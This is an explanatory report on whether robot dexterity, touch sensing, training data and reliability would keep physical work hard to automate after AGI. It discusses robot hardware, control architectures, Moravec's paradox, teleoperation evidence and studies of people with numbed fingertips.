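# Whether robot dexterity and control would remain a bottleneck after AGI

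## The question, and how robots are controlled today

Robots weld car bodies, move warehouse stock and vacuum floors, but no robot yet does the wide range of work that people do with their hands. Forecasters disagree about how long this limitation would last once software could do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. Some expect capable robots within a few years of that point, because the software could control existing machines and do the remaining research. Others expect poor touch sensing, scarce training data and mechanical wear to hold robots back for decades.

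In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee estimate when AI systems could keep themselves running, and growing, if every human died, which is a demanding version of the question. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance of never. It would require robots in every mine and chip factory, so neither figure is a forecast of when robots could do *most* physical work, but the reasons behind them apply to that question too. Cotra leans towards thinking that today's humanoid robots are of little use because they have bad brains. Lee thinks their bodies also fall far short. According to Cotra, he would not be surprised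 to see good enough brains within ten years, in which case most of his fifty years would come after artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### What counts as AGI, and two kinds of delay

In this report, AGI means an AI system that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely through a computer. The answer depends partly on this definition. If AGI had to be able to fix a boiler, there could be no lag between AGI and capable robots, because the robots would have to exist before anyone called a system AGI. If AGI only had to do programming and paperwork, real-time control of a machine would be a separate skill that might come much later. Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills easy for people have been hard for machines and the reverse, gives some reason to expect that delay. The remote-work definition falls between these two. People already fly drones and operate surgical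 robots remotely, so on a literal reading AGI could pilot any robot about as well as a human pilot can. But "essentially all" allows exceptions. Very few remote jobs consist of steering a robot hand, so a system could take over almost the whole remote labour market while still being poor at that task.

Physical work could still be delayed after AGI arrives, for two reasons. *Design delay* is time lost because nobody yet knows which robots to build or how to control them. *Production delay* is time lost because too few robots of a known design exist. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, when a robot that loads parts into machine tools already works but only a few thousand have been built. If factories need three years to build the millions that industry could use, those three years are production delay. Suppose also that in 2030 nobody knows how to design a robot that can reach behind a wall panel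 and seat an electrical connector by feel. If it takes five years to find a hand and a control method that work, and factories then need another three to build the robots, this job is delayed until 2038, and five of the eight years are design delay.

Design and manufacturing can overlap, so the total delay may be shorter than the sum of the two. Engineers could design the connector robot while factories are still producing the machine loaders, in which case a two-year design problem might hardly delay the wider economy. Estimates also tend to mix the two delays. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to somewhere between a hundred million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Some of that time is for building factories, but some is for the engineering that turns a machine that runs for a few days into one that runs for years, which is design work.

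### What is inside a robot

A robot arm is a chain of stiff links with a motor at each joint and a gripper, hand or tool at the end. A humanoid adds a torso, a second arm and usually legs, and must balance while using its arms. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the components and the compromises each one requires.

Most joints use electric motors, which spin fast but produce little torque, so a gearbox trades speed for torque. If the motor turns *N* times for each turn of the joint, the joint moves at 1/*N* of the motor's speed and delivers roughly *N* times its torque, less friction. The motor's inertia, felt at the joint, grows with *N*². A ratio of 100 gives about a hundred times the torque, but makes the spinning part of the motor feel ten thousand times heavier to anything that pushes on the joint. Such a joint doesn't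 yield easily when it bumps into something, and it is hard to estimate the load on it from the motor's current. Lower gearing makes the joint more yielding but requires a larger motor, which has to shed more heat. That heat rises with the square of the current, so a joint that can lift a load for a moment may be unable to hold it without overheating.

Robots use several kinds of sensors. Encoders measure the angle of each shaft. Cameras show the scene, though the hand often blocks a head-mounted camera's view of the contact, where the difficult part of the task happens. A force sensor in the wrist measures the load passing through it. In one common design for fingertip touch sensors, a tiny camera inside the finger films a soft skin as it deforms. The US company Figure, in *Introducing Helix 02*, describes fingertips that register forces as small as three grams. However, soft skins wear and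 their readings drift, and a calibration or learned model has to convert the skin's image into a force.

When stiff objects touch, small position errors produce large forces. Contact force is roughly stiffness times position error, so at a combined stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a one-millimetre error produces about 100 newtons, the weight of a ten-kilogram sack. Controllers limit these forces by making the arm behave like a spring and damper, set to be soft for fitting a peg and stiff for carrying a load. The arm only behaves softly if the controller's corrections arrive in time.

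Every joint is controlled by a fast loop that reads the sensors, compares the readings with a target and adjusts the motor, hundreds or thousands of times a second. A correction that arrives Δ seconds late lags a disturbance of angular frequency ω by an angle ωΔ. With a delay of a tenth of a second and a wobble of five cycles a second, the lag is half a cycle, so the correction pushes the joint the way it was already going and makes the wobble worse. Large AI models usually take about a tenth of a second or longer to process one camera image, so designers keep the fast loop close to the motors and let a slower model decide what to do.

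Figure's humanoid is an example of this arrangement. In the earlier version, described in *Helix*, a model that interprets images and language ran 7 to 9 times a second, and a network below it issued movement commands 200 times a second. Helix 02 adds a bottom layer that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

Either a person or an AI model can fill the top layer. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), a person with a virtual-reality controller sends targets for the head, arms, hands and walking speed 20 times a second, while a learned controller on the robot runs 100 times a second to keep it upright. In *HITCH* (2026), a general vision-language model gives instructions for individual body parts, a planner turns them into a whole-body movement, and a learned tracker carries it out. The case for a short lag relies on this interchangeability, since an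 AGI would only have to replace the person or model at the top. The argument holds only where the lower layers are good enough, as they often are for walking. If no lower layer can control a wire slipping between two fingers, an AGI sending a few commands a second would still be clumsy at that task, however intelligent it was.

### How the controllers learn

Roboticists call the program that turns sensor readings into movements a *policy*, and it is now usually a trained neural network. The leading kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the type to Google's RT-2 of 2023. Developers start from a model that has already learned about objects and words from the web, then train it further to produce actions. Researchers usually write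 the policy as π(*A* | *o*), which means that it takes an observation *o* (images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions) and produces a chunk *A* of several future actions.

Chunks let a slow model send commands quickly. The largest RT-2 ran one to three times a second. π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a desktop graphics card, yet it can send a robot up to 50 commands a second because the robot plays out one chunk while the model computes the next. But as *Physical AI* points out, playing a planned sequence quickly is different from reacting quickly. While it plays out a chunk, the robot acts on an old image. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a further layer that Google DeepMind adds above the VLA, a reasoning model that plans a task lasting several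 minutes and tracks its progress while the VLA moves the body.

Developers train these policies in three main ways, and most serious systems combine them.

Most training recipes start with imitation. A person pilots the robot through a task (*teleoperation*), often in virtual reality, while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. The network then learns to predict the person's next movement from the same inputs. A single narrow skill takes surprisingly few demonstrations. A 2023 method called ACT learned fine two-handed tasks from 50 each. Training a model on a broad range of tasks takes far more data. By Kadam and Parsa's count, π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot data and LingBot-VLA, a model from early 2026, used about 20,000. Once a broad model exists, adapting it to a new body takes less data. Parada reports that the version of Google DeepMind's VLA that runs on the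 robot itself typically adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. Imitation is inherently prone to compounding errors, because a small slip takes the robot into a position that no demonstrator visited, where its next prediction is worse. Predicting movements in chunks reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a score instead of a teacher. It tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and shifts towards whatever scored well. This can take an enormous number of attempts, so most of it happens in simulation. Figure trained its balance layer in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, rewarding it for following over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes a robot that played real football after more than 140 years of simulated matches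 against itself, though it trained on drills based on human movement before the free play. Real robots can also learn by trial and error. RECAP, a method Kadam and Parsa describe, estimates how much better than expected each action turned out and trains the policy to favour the good ones. On the hardest of its tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. It still needed experts to step in and correct the robot.

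Video and simulation can also supply examples to copy, in quantities no team of pilots could match. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 was trained partly on 20,000 hours of film shot from people's own viewpoint, and Qwen-VLA partly on 7.2 million simulated movement sequences. But film doesn't include motor commands. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who objects that pictures of people doing things do not reveal the detailed motions, and that recovering three dimensions from two is very hard. One way round this is to train a network to predict the next frames of a video together with the robot's actions. The network learns how objects move from film, and how to act from a smaller set of robot recordings. The developers of DreamZero, a model of this kind with only about 500 hours of robot data, report that it made more than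 twice the average progress of leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks. Simulated examples do include the commands, but a policy that works in the simulator does worse on the real robot, because the simulator gets friction or soft materials slightly wrong. This drop in performance is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects the field to settle on the approach used for language models, which is imitation on a vast scale followed by reinforcement learning. For robots, the reinforcement learning would take place in simulators built from real scenes. If so, the method is already known, and the remaining work is to scale it up and build good simulators. Sceptics doubt that this method will work for contact-heavy tasks.

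### Four suspected obstacles, and what depends on them

In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described general humanoids as a problem roughly "a few years away". Six months later the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Forecasts differ this much because people disagree about what is holding robots back, and there are four main possible bottlenecks.

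One possible bottleneck is the body, especially its sense of touch. Lee gives the example of picking something up without crushing it, which a human hand does using a great many touch sensors and very fine movements. Cotra offers a useful test in reply, asking whether somebody could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the knowledge exists but nobody has enough reason to pay for it, and an AI that could control the hand well would provide that reason. If not, the hand still has to be designed, which would cause delay.

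Training data is another obstacle. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the largest language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments). Much of that text was already available on the web. LingBot-VLA's 20,000 hours of data amount to a little over two years of continuous robot operation, while Goldberg has put the shortfall at 100,000 years. Better simulation could fill this gap, so simulators' poor handling of contact is also an obstacle. It looks like the one AGI is best placed to tackle, since writing a simulator is programming and physics. However, checking the simulator against real rubber and cable requires physical tests.

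Both the policy and the hardware also have to be reliable. Kadam and Parsa report a test in which two well-known VLAs, both above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark, fell to zero when the testers moved the objects slightly. Results on real production lines are much better. In a November 2026 trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's newest models sorted metal brackets with 96% success, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The site adds that the company disclosed neither the number of attempts nor the pace of the line. A 96% success rate still means one mistake in every 25 tries. Lee recalls that Waymo's cars handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Hardware wear is a separate problem, since a better policy won't fix an elbow motor that grinds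 down after a week.

The length of the lag also affects when *automated force* could exist, meaning armed force that can fight and keep itself supplied and repaired with few or no people. A government or an AI system that has replaced its soldiers but not its mechanics and munitions workers still depends on people who can refuse. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and that the kind of danger changes once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because a few coerced people or willing defectors would then be enough. Lee thinks the number would probably take a long time to fall that low, because the last 1% of jobs are scattered across the world and include on-site work at places like a mine in Chile. Some weapons need very little dexterity, so automated force might be possible before robots can do everything else.

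## Theory: Moravec's paradox and what general intelligence includes

Arguments for a long lag between AGI and capable robots usually start from Moravec's paradox, while arguments for a short lag start from the claim that AGI, as software able to do every remote job, could also work a robot's controls. Each argument has a premise that is weaker than it looks.

### Moravec's argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec (1991) recounts its history in *The Universal Robot*. By 1965, computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. When laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two computers that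 played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could offer only a complicated, unreliable machine to move the pieces.

His explanation has four premises:

1. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract reasoning for perhaps less than 100,000.
2. Long selection produces intricate and efficient machinery, so the brain is much better organised for seeing and moving than for reasoning.
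3. People don't notice this, because everyone has the older skills and exercises them without thinking.
4. How hard a skill is to automate depends on how much machinery it needs, however easy it feels.

If all four hold, engineers should automate reasoning first, and perception and movement last.

In 1991, Moravec judged that ordinary computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about level in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) calculates the computing power needed to match the brain, starting from the retina. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000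 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

Hardware that powerful is now common in data centres. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to a single Nvidia H100 chip. Robots still handle objects much worse than people do, so a shortage of processing speed can't be the main obstacle, and the fourth premise needs some other measure of difficulty.

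The first two premises need repair as well, because a skill's age alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. Animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before any primate had a grasping hand, yet of the two skills, walking is the one machines have largely acquired. In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, describes a four-legged robot that climbs over rubble and sells for about $2,000. Erdil gives basic communication as another exception, since it is also old but computers exchange information far faster than people. He therefore proposes that a skill should be hard to automate if it is old *and* doing it better helped an animal leave more descendants. Communicating well brings little advantage to an animal whose companions communicate badly, so selection on it was weak until recently.

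The size of the genome also limits what evolution can have supplied. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would fill about 100 terabytes. A genome therefore cannot store a finished skill such as tying a knot. It can specify a body, some instincts and a way of learning, and each child then has to learn to use its hands. This makes the evolutionary argument somewhat less discouraging. Even if a machine learned less well than a child, it could compensate with more data, as language models have done, without repeating everything that evolution did.

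### A law, a habit of research or an accident of data

Even with Erdil's repair, the paradox generalises from a handful of cases. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has tested it. A test would plot how hard a fair sample of tasks is for people against how hard it is for machines. Researchers instead concentrate on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, because they make good challenges, and on tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because they make useful products. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Leaving out those last two groups produces a negative correlation among the remaining tasks. *Moravec's Paradox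 Comes From The Availability Heuristic* concludes, more mildly, that the two difficulty rankings are poorly aligned rather than opposite.

This is a good objection to the paradox as a law about all tasks. It is a weaker objection to the narrower observation that matters for robots, because that observation concerns only physical work, which includes plumbing whether or not researchers find it interesting.

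Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. People used to cite it as an illustration of the paradox, until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked the graphics chips to run them. So a skill that has looked hard for decades can become easy within a couple of years, and Narayanan warns that the paradox gives false comfort to anyone who feels safe from robots because of it. But the example also fits Moravec's account rather well, since he had said that machine vision needed faster computers.

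Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. The early programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed domains with fixed rules, and Narayanan regarded open-ended scientific reasoning as unsolved. His view of scientific reasoning dated quickly. By August 2026, AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The distinction between closed and open domains is still useful because it also applies to movement. Welding arms have worked well for decades in fenced cells, which are almost as closed as a chessboard, but robots struggle in open settings such as a stranger's kitchen.

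In December 2024, Erdil used a refined version of the paradox to predict that AI would take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Erdil reasoned that skills evolution has selected for heavily vary little between people, and that people mistake this low variation for ease. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, whereas the best mathematicians are many times as productive as typical ones. The predicted order has held so far, but that doesn't show evolution is the reason, because software engineering also had abundant written examples for a model to learn from and plumbing did not. Mathematics and research are a better test, since Erdil thought a shortage of good data was the one obstacle there and expected paid experts and synthetic examples to overcome it. But developers can produce extra mathematics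 problems far more cheaply than extra hours of plumbing data, so data may still explain part of the order.

Goldberg, who thinks the paradox is undeniable, suggests that another cause is the number of ways a body can move. An object in space can travel in three directions and rotate about three axes. A hand adds about 20 more ways to move, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with each. Language, by contrast, is a single string drawn from perhaps 20,000 common words. But the number of possibilities cannot be the whole explanation. If each of 20 finger joints had ten settings, a hand would have 10²⁰ postures, which is fewer than the number of possible five-word strings. Movement is also a sequence, so its total is larger still, but language models never searched every possible string. They learned which strings people actually produce from an enormous record of text, and nobody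 had a comparable record of hands at work.

On any of these readings, the paradox implies an order of events but not the time between them. Moravec's own forecasts show how that interval depends on the rate of progress. In 1991 he put the improvement in computing at a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold deficit would take about forty years to close. By 1998 the pace was a thousandfold every ten years, which would close the same deficit in about twenty. If the remaining obstacle is data or research effort, the interval depends on how fast people and machines can supply it, and AGI might change that rate a great deal.

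Moravec himself did not forecast decades of clumsy robots after AGI. In his 1991 timetable, robots would learn by reward and punishment in the 2010s, rehearse tasks in simulation in the 2020s and reason in the 2030s. He expected other researchers to perfect machine reasoning over the same decades, so that the two lines of work would be combined in one machine.

### Whether an AGI could work the controls

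Binder's argument for a short lag starts from the other end, with what an AGI must be able to do:

1. An AGI can do every job that a person can do remotely.
2. Those jobs between them require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning. Binder's examples are mechanical engineering and animation.
3. Anyone with those abilities can learn to operate machinery. People typically become passable on an unfamiliar machine within hours and proficient within months.
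4. Suitable machines exist, or engineers could build them fairly easily.

It would follow that an AGI could do physical work as soon as it had machines to operate.

The second premise is the weakest. Mechanical engineers and animators reason about space and motion, but they work at their own pace, and an animator who gets a fall wrong can redraw it. Only a few remote jobs, such as flying drones, depend on real-time control, and an AI could fail at those and still qualify as AGI.

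The third premise overlooks earlier practice. Someone who learns to drive an excavator in a week has already spent twenty years reaching for things and dropping them. If Moravec is right, those years, and the inherited ability to learn from them, make up most of what the skill requires, and the week on the excavator adds little. An AGI would need some equivalent. It might get one from video and simulation, but an AGI that can do remote work would not necessarily have it. However, Moravec noted in 1998 that engineers can copy what one robot has learned into all the others, whereas animals learn individually. If a machine takes 3,000 hours to master, a hundred robots practising at once could complete those hours in a little over a day, provided they could pool what they learned efficiently, and nobody would have to repeat the practice for that model of robot.

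A sharper version of the argument appeared in a reader's reply to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. The essay disputes the idea that superintelligent AI would simply solve robotics, citing scarce training data, slow physical experiments and inadequate hands. The reader answered that after an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems building better AI systems), all robotics becomes "no harder than teleoperated robotics". People can operate an arbitrary remote-controlled robot well after hours of practice, so if AI systems were no better at it than people, no real intelligence explosion would have taken place. The reader was imagining AI systems piloting the robots directly, whereas Inference Magazine had imagined AI researchers designing better robot software.

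Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, builds much the same idea into his definition of AGI. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he describes AGI as capable of founding companies, doing research, learning new skills and "using arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice". This definition guarantees that AGI can control robots, but it may also delay the date at which any system counts as AGI. In the comments, a reader objected that manipulating the physical world is a very different problem from invention, and that current language models are unsuited to it. Byrnes replied that he was talking about AGI as he had defined it, and the reader conceded. They did not settle whether an AI that can found companies and do research could also pilot a robot, which is the question Binder's second premise is meant to answer.

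Even if AGI does include this skill, the argument shows only that it would do at least as well as a skilled human pilot using the same robot for the same task. That would remove the design delay for every job that pilots can already do well with existing machines, leaving the production delay. The AGI might still fail at jobs that pilots can't do because the machine isn't good enough. Inference Magazine cites a count of about 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand, compared with 94 tactile sensors in a robot hand from the Chinese company Unitree. A better pilot could make better use of those 94 readings, but would still lack any touch information that the sensors don't detect.

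### Poor motor control and slow models

Current AI models give some idea of how a system could be good at remote work and bad at piloting. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) lists the reasons researchers have given for not letting language models control robots directly: the models are slow, their spatial reasoning is poor, and they have a weak understanding of cause and physics. Isola thinks these limitations are starting to disappear with models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, though robots these models control still perform far worse than robots with dedicated software.

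If the weakness in motor control persisted, an AGI could train a separate policy for the robot, as human engineers do, without being dexterous itself. But this would lose the appeal of piloting, which is that an AGI could use robots almost immediately. Training a new policy would require robot data, simulators and physical trials, so how long the lag lasted would again depend on how quickly AI could do robotics research.

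The objection about speed is easier to answer, at least in part. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something seen, yet human pilots can do useful work with robots because the robot's own controllers handle balance and contact forces. To match a human pilot, an AGI would have to issue sensible commands a few times a second. Language-model agents often take longer because they reason before each command and then send it over the internet. Faster chips would reduce the first delay, and running the model near the robot would reduce the second. Isola expects engineers to overcome both. The objection still applies only where the robot's own controllers are inadequate, because neither a human nor an AGI can react quickly enough from a distance to replace them.

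A robot can grasp an object without predicting exactly how it will move, so the unpredictability of contact is a weaker reason for pessimism than it first appears. Sceptics sometimes argue that contact is too unpredictable for any amount of intelligence to master. Goldberg gives the example of pushing a pencil across a table with one finger. The pencil soon rotates away, in a direction that depends on microscopic contacts underneath it, and Goldberg thinks no model could ever predict the movement exactly. People can't predict it either, but they can grasp the pencil by curling their fingers around it so that it has nowhere to go, and then closing them. Roboticists call this caging, and a controller needs only a rough idea of friction to do it.

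If piloting works, the improvement could spread quickly. Developers now customise most robot software for each type of machine and run it on the robot itself. Isola points out that a general model in a data centre could operate any connected robot whose sensors and motors it could access, without new parts. Existing robots would become more useful within weeks of a software update, although the update would not increase the number of robots.

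### A growth model that assumes the lag

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what would happen to wages if physical work did stay hard to automate. The starting point is a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AGI can do any task given enough computing power, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Bara divides tasks into cognitive and physical ones. The amount of any task that gets done is

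*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power devoted to the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. For cognitive tasks α is finite and fairly small. For physical tasks it is much larger, and for some that the economy cannot grow without, Bara makes it infinite.

Total output then combines cognitive work *X*c and physical work *X*p:

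*Y* = *A* · *X*c^(1−β) · *X*p^β

Here *A* is productivity and β lies between 0 and 1. With this formula and competitive markets, each kind of work earns a share of income equal to its exponent. Machines eventually do all the cognitive work, but if people still do the physical work, they keep receiving a share β of all income, however large the economy becomes. People can also keep essential physical jobs when α is finite, if computing power stops growing before there is enough to replace them. The bottleneck slows growth but doesn't stop it; with β at one half and a fixed workforce of constant productivity, output grows at half the rate of computing power.

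Bara's numerical example has cognitive work automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap of roughly 80 years follows directly from two assumptions, that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and that computing power grows at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year:

lag = ln(10⁷) / 0.2 ≈ 81 years

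If the ratio were 100 instead of ten million, the same formula would give 23 years. If computing power also grew at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year, slightly more than doubling annually, the formula would give about six years.

The evidence for the ratio is thin. Bara puts dexterous manipulation at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and cites Erdil's Epoch AI essay on the paradox, but that essay contains no such estimate and gives a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ for the entire brain. The example also seems to use an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as the total for a year. Correcting that alone would put the automation of physical work about six years in the future and the automation of cognitive work about 75 years in the past, so the dates cannot serve as a forecast.

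The infinite cost is even harder to defend as the physical limit Bara describes, because human bodies do these tasks every day on a modest supply of energy. It is better read as a stand-in for tasks that nobody has yet worked out how to automate. Bodies appear nowhere else in the equations, and computing power is the only substitute for a worker, so a missing touch sensor or a gearbox that wears out can enter only as a higher α. The model shows who would earn what if the lag were long, but the length of the lag depends on the ratio between the two costs, which Bara leaves for future work to measure.

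## Remote-controlled robots, prostheses and numbed fingers: what bodies can do

A robot may fail at a job because its body or its controller is inadequate, and having a person operate it helps to show which. If a pilot can fold a shirt through a robot, then its arms, grippers and cameras are good enough for folding shirts, and if the robot can't do it alone, the problem must be in its software. This inference holds only for the speed and conditions of the trial. A pilot who takes ten minutes to load a dishwasher hasn't shown that the robot could do it in two, or every day for a year.

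A failure is much less informative than a success, because the fault could lie with the machine, the interface or the pilot. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by Brooks, quotes a list of pilots' handicaps from Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with him. Pilots have no good standard way to feel the forces at the robot's wrists. They can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and they can feel almost nothing that the robot touches. Judging from videos, Holson guessed that pilots could place things to within one to three centimetres. An AI connected directly to the robot would avoid most of these handicaps, because it could read every touch sensor and command each finger separately. What piloted robots can do is therefore a lower bound on what the hardware can do. Because pilots feel so little, each success is also evidence that the task can be done mainly by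 sight.

### What pilots have done

People have long used remote control in places they cannot easily reach. Operators use underwater vehicles to turn valves on the seabed, and surgeons use robotic instruments to stitch tissue inside a patient's body. But both depend on careful preparation. Engineers design subsea fittings so that machines can join them, and surgical robots carry instruments made for the operation.

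Most evidence about less specialised work comes from recordings that developers collect to train robots. Binder, who argues for a short lag, looked through these datasets and found a fairly broad range of light household and tabletop tasks, done mostly with grippers much simpler than a human hand. Remote operators have done similar chores with humanoids. When the Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a household humanoid made by 1X, an operator in a headset used it to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. An earlier version cooked a steak dinner the same way. OODA Loop reports that 1X staff can also take over customers' robots at scheduled times for chores NEO can't yet do alone.

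Holson's "Humanoid Olympic Games" allow a better comparison of body and controller. In September 2025 he proposed 15 chores, such as using a key and cleaning a greasy pan, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Its staff piloted a robot with simple grippers through each chore many times, then trained a policy on the recordings. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, with under nine hours of data for most tasks.

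The robot could not do two of the hardest chores because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a metal tool. For the chores the robot did learn, pilots had already shown that the body could do the work, so most of the failures probably came from the controller. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence makes the same point more generally in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, saying that even simple robots do not yet perform at the level of a human operator. For light work, this supports Cotra's suspicion that today's robots have bad brains rather than bad bodies.

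There is little evidence of robots doing heavier work. Binder found few examples of general-purpose robots using tools or applying much force, and no humanoid using power tools or digging. Choreographed videos also reveal little about reliability. Binder attributes the gap to product choices, since safety matters more than strength in a home robot and industrial arms already lift up to 2,300 kilograms. DroneXL (2025) reports that the 30-kilogram NEO can lift 70 kilograms and carry 25. Robots can therefore be strong, but Binder concedes that no existing actuator combines the strength, precision and give of a human arm, all of which a mechanic needs at once to free a seized bolt without snapping it.

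### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks thinks that recordings of movement, however plentiful, will not make robots dexterous, because they leave out touch. To support this, he points out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all relied on earlier work that had already extracted what people need from the signal, even though they seem to learn everything from raw data. Speech systems use methods that telephone engineers developed to compress calls while keeping them intelligible. Image networks apply the same small feature detectors across the whole picture, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to preserve speech.

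Nobody has developed a general way to record a touch, send it somewhere else and play it back to another person, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal a robot needs. The signal is also complicated. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. They come in four types, which differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, others detect stretching of the skin, and sensors in the muscles and tendons measure length and tension.

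To show how much touch matters, Brooks cites two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she repeats the task after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles several attempts to take a match from the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn the match she eventually grasps. She lights it, but takes about four times as long.

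Brooks concludes that the leading companies are collecting the wrong data. When he wrote in September 2025, Tesla was filming workers with cameras on helmets and backpacks, and Figure planned to teach its robots from first-person video. Neither method records force. He also suspects that robots should be learning something other than a policy that reacts to current sensor readings, since people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expected researchers to take years to work this out, more years to reach solid demonstrations, and still more to make a product customers would buy.

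This argument combines two claims, that human-level dexterity requires rich touch and that nobody is gathering the touch data to teach it. The second claim is becoming less true. Brooks himself describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it. The robot hand's sensors record contact while the wearer feels the forces on its joints. The Robot Report describes a commercial glove from Tacta that has 256 touch sensors on each fingertip and records force and motion as employees work on a factory floor. Developers no longer have to rely on video alone, although these projects have not shown that such recordings produce dexterity.

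Holson's chores count against the first claim, at least in its stronger versions. Brooks had cited them as examples of what humanoids would need to master. Holson expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robot did both with cameras alone. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingertips bending and the bread flattening under the knife, and the network can infer the force from that. The results led Holson to cut his minimum estimate for home robots from 15 years to six. However, the robot succeeds about half the time, which is still far from human dexterity, and its cameras need a clear view. When asked how a robot could find keys in a pocket, Holson said nobody knows yet.

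### People who cannot feel their fingers

Binder draws the opposite conclusion from the numbed fingers. People with anaesthetised fingertips become clumsy, but they can still pick things up and can even lift a glass that is full to the brim without spilling it. On this view, touch mainly makes hands faster and more reliable, and a machine given more time could manage with less of it.

Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, tested this on a harder task. A surgeon numbed the thumb, index and middle fingers of 11 volunteers, who moved metal pegs 6 millimetres wide in and out of holes 6.5 millimetres wide. All of them completed the task, but they took markedly longer and controlled their forces less well. In five of the volunteers, the gaze normally ran about 159 milliseconds ahead of the hand while they were placing pegs,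 which let them look towards the next target. With numbed fingers, this lead fell to about 73 milliseconds. The volunteers kept their eyes close to the numbed hand even when it was empty. Watching the hand leaves a person less attention for what comes next. A robot could avoid some of this problem by using one camera for the hand and another for the rest of the scene.

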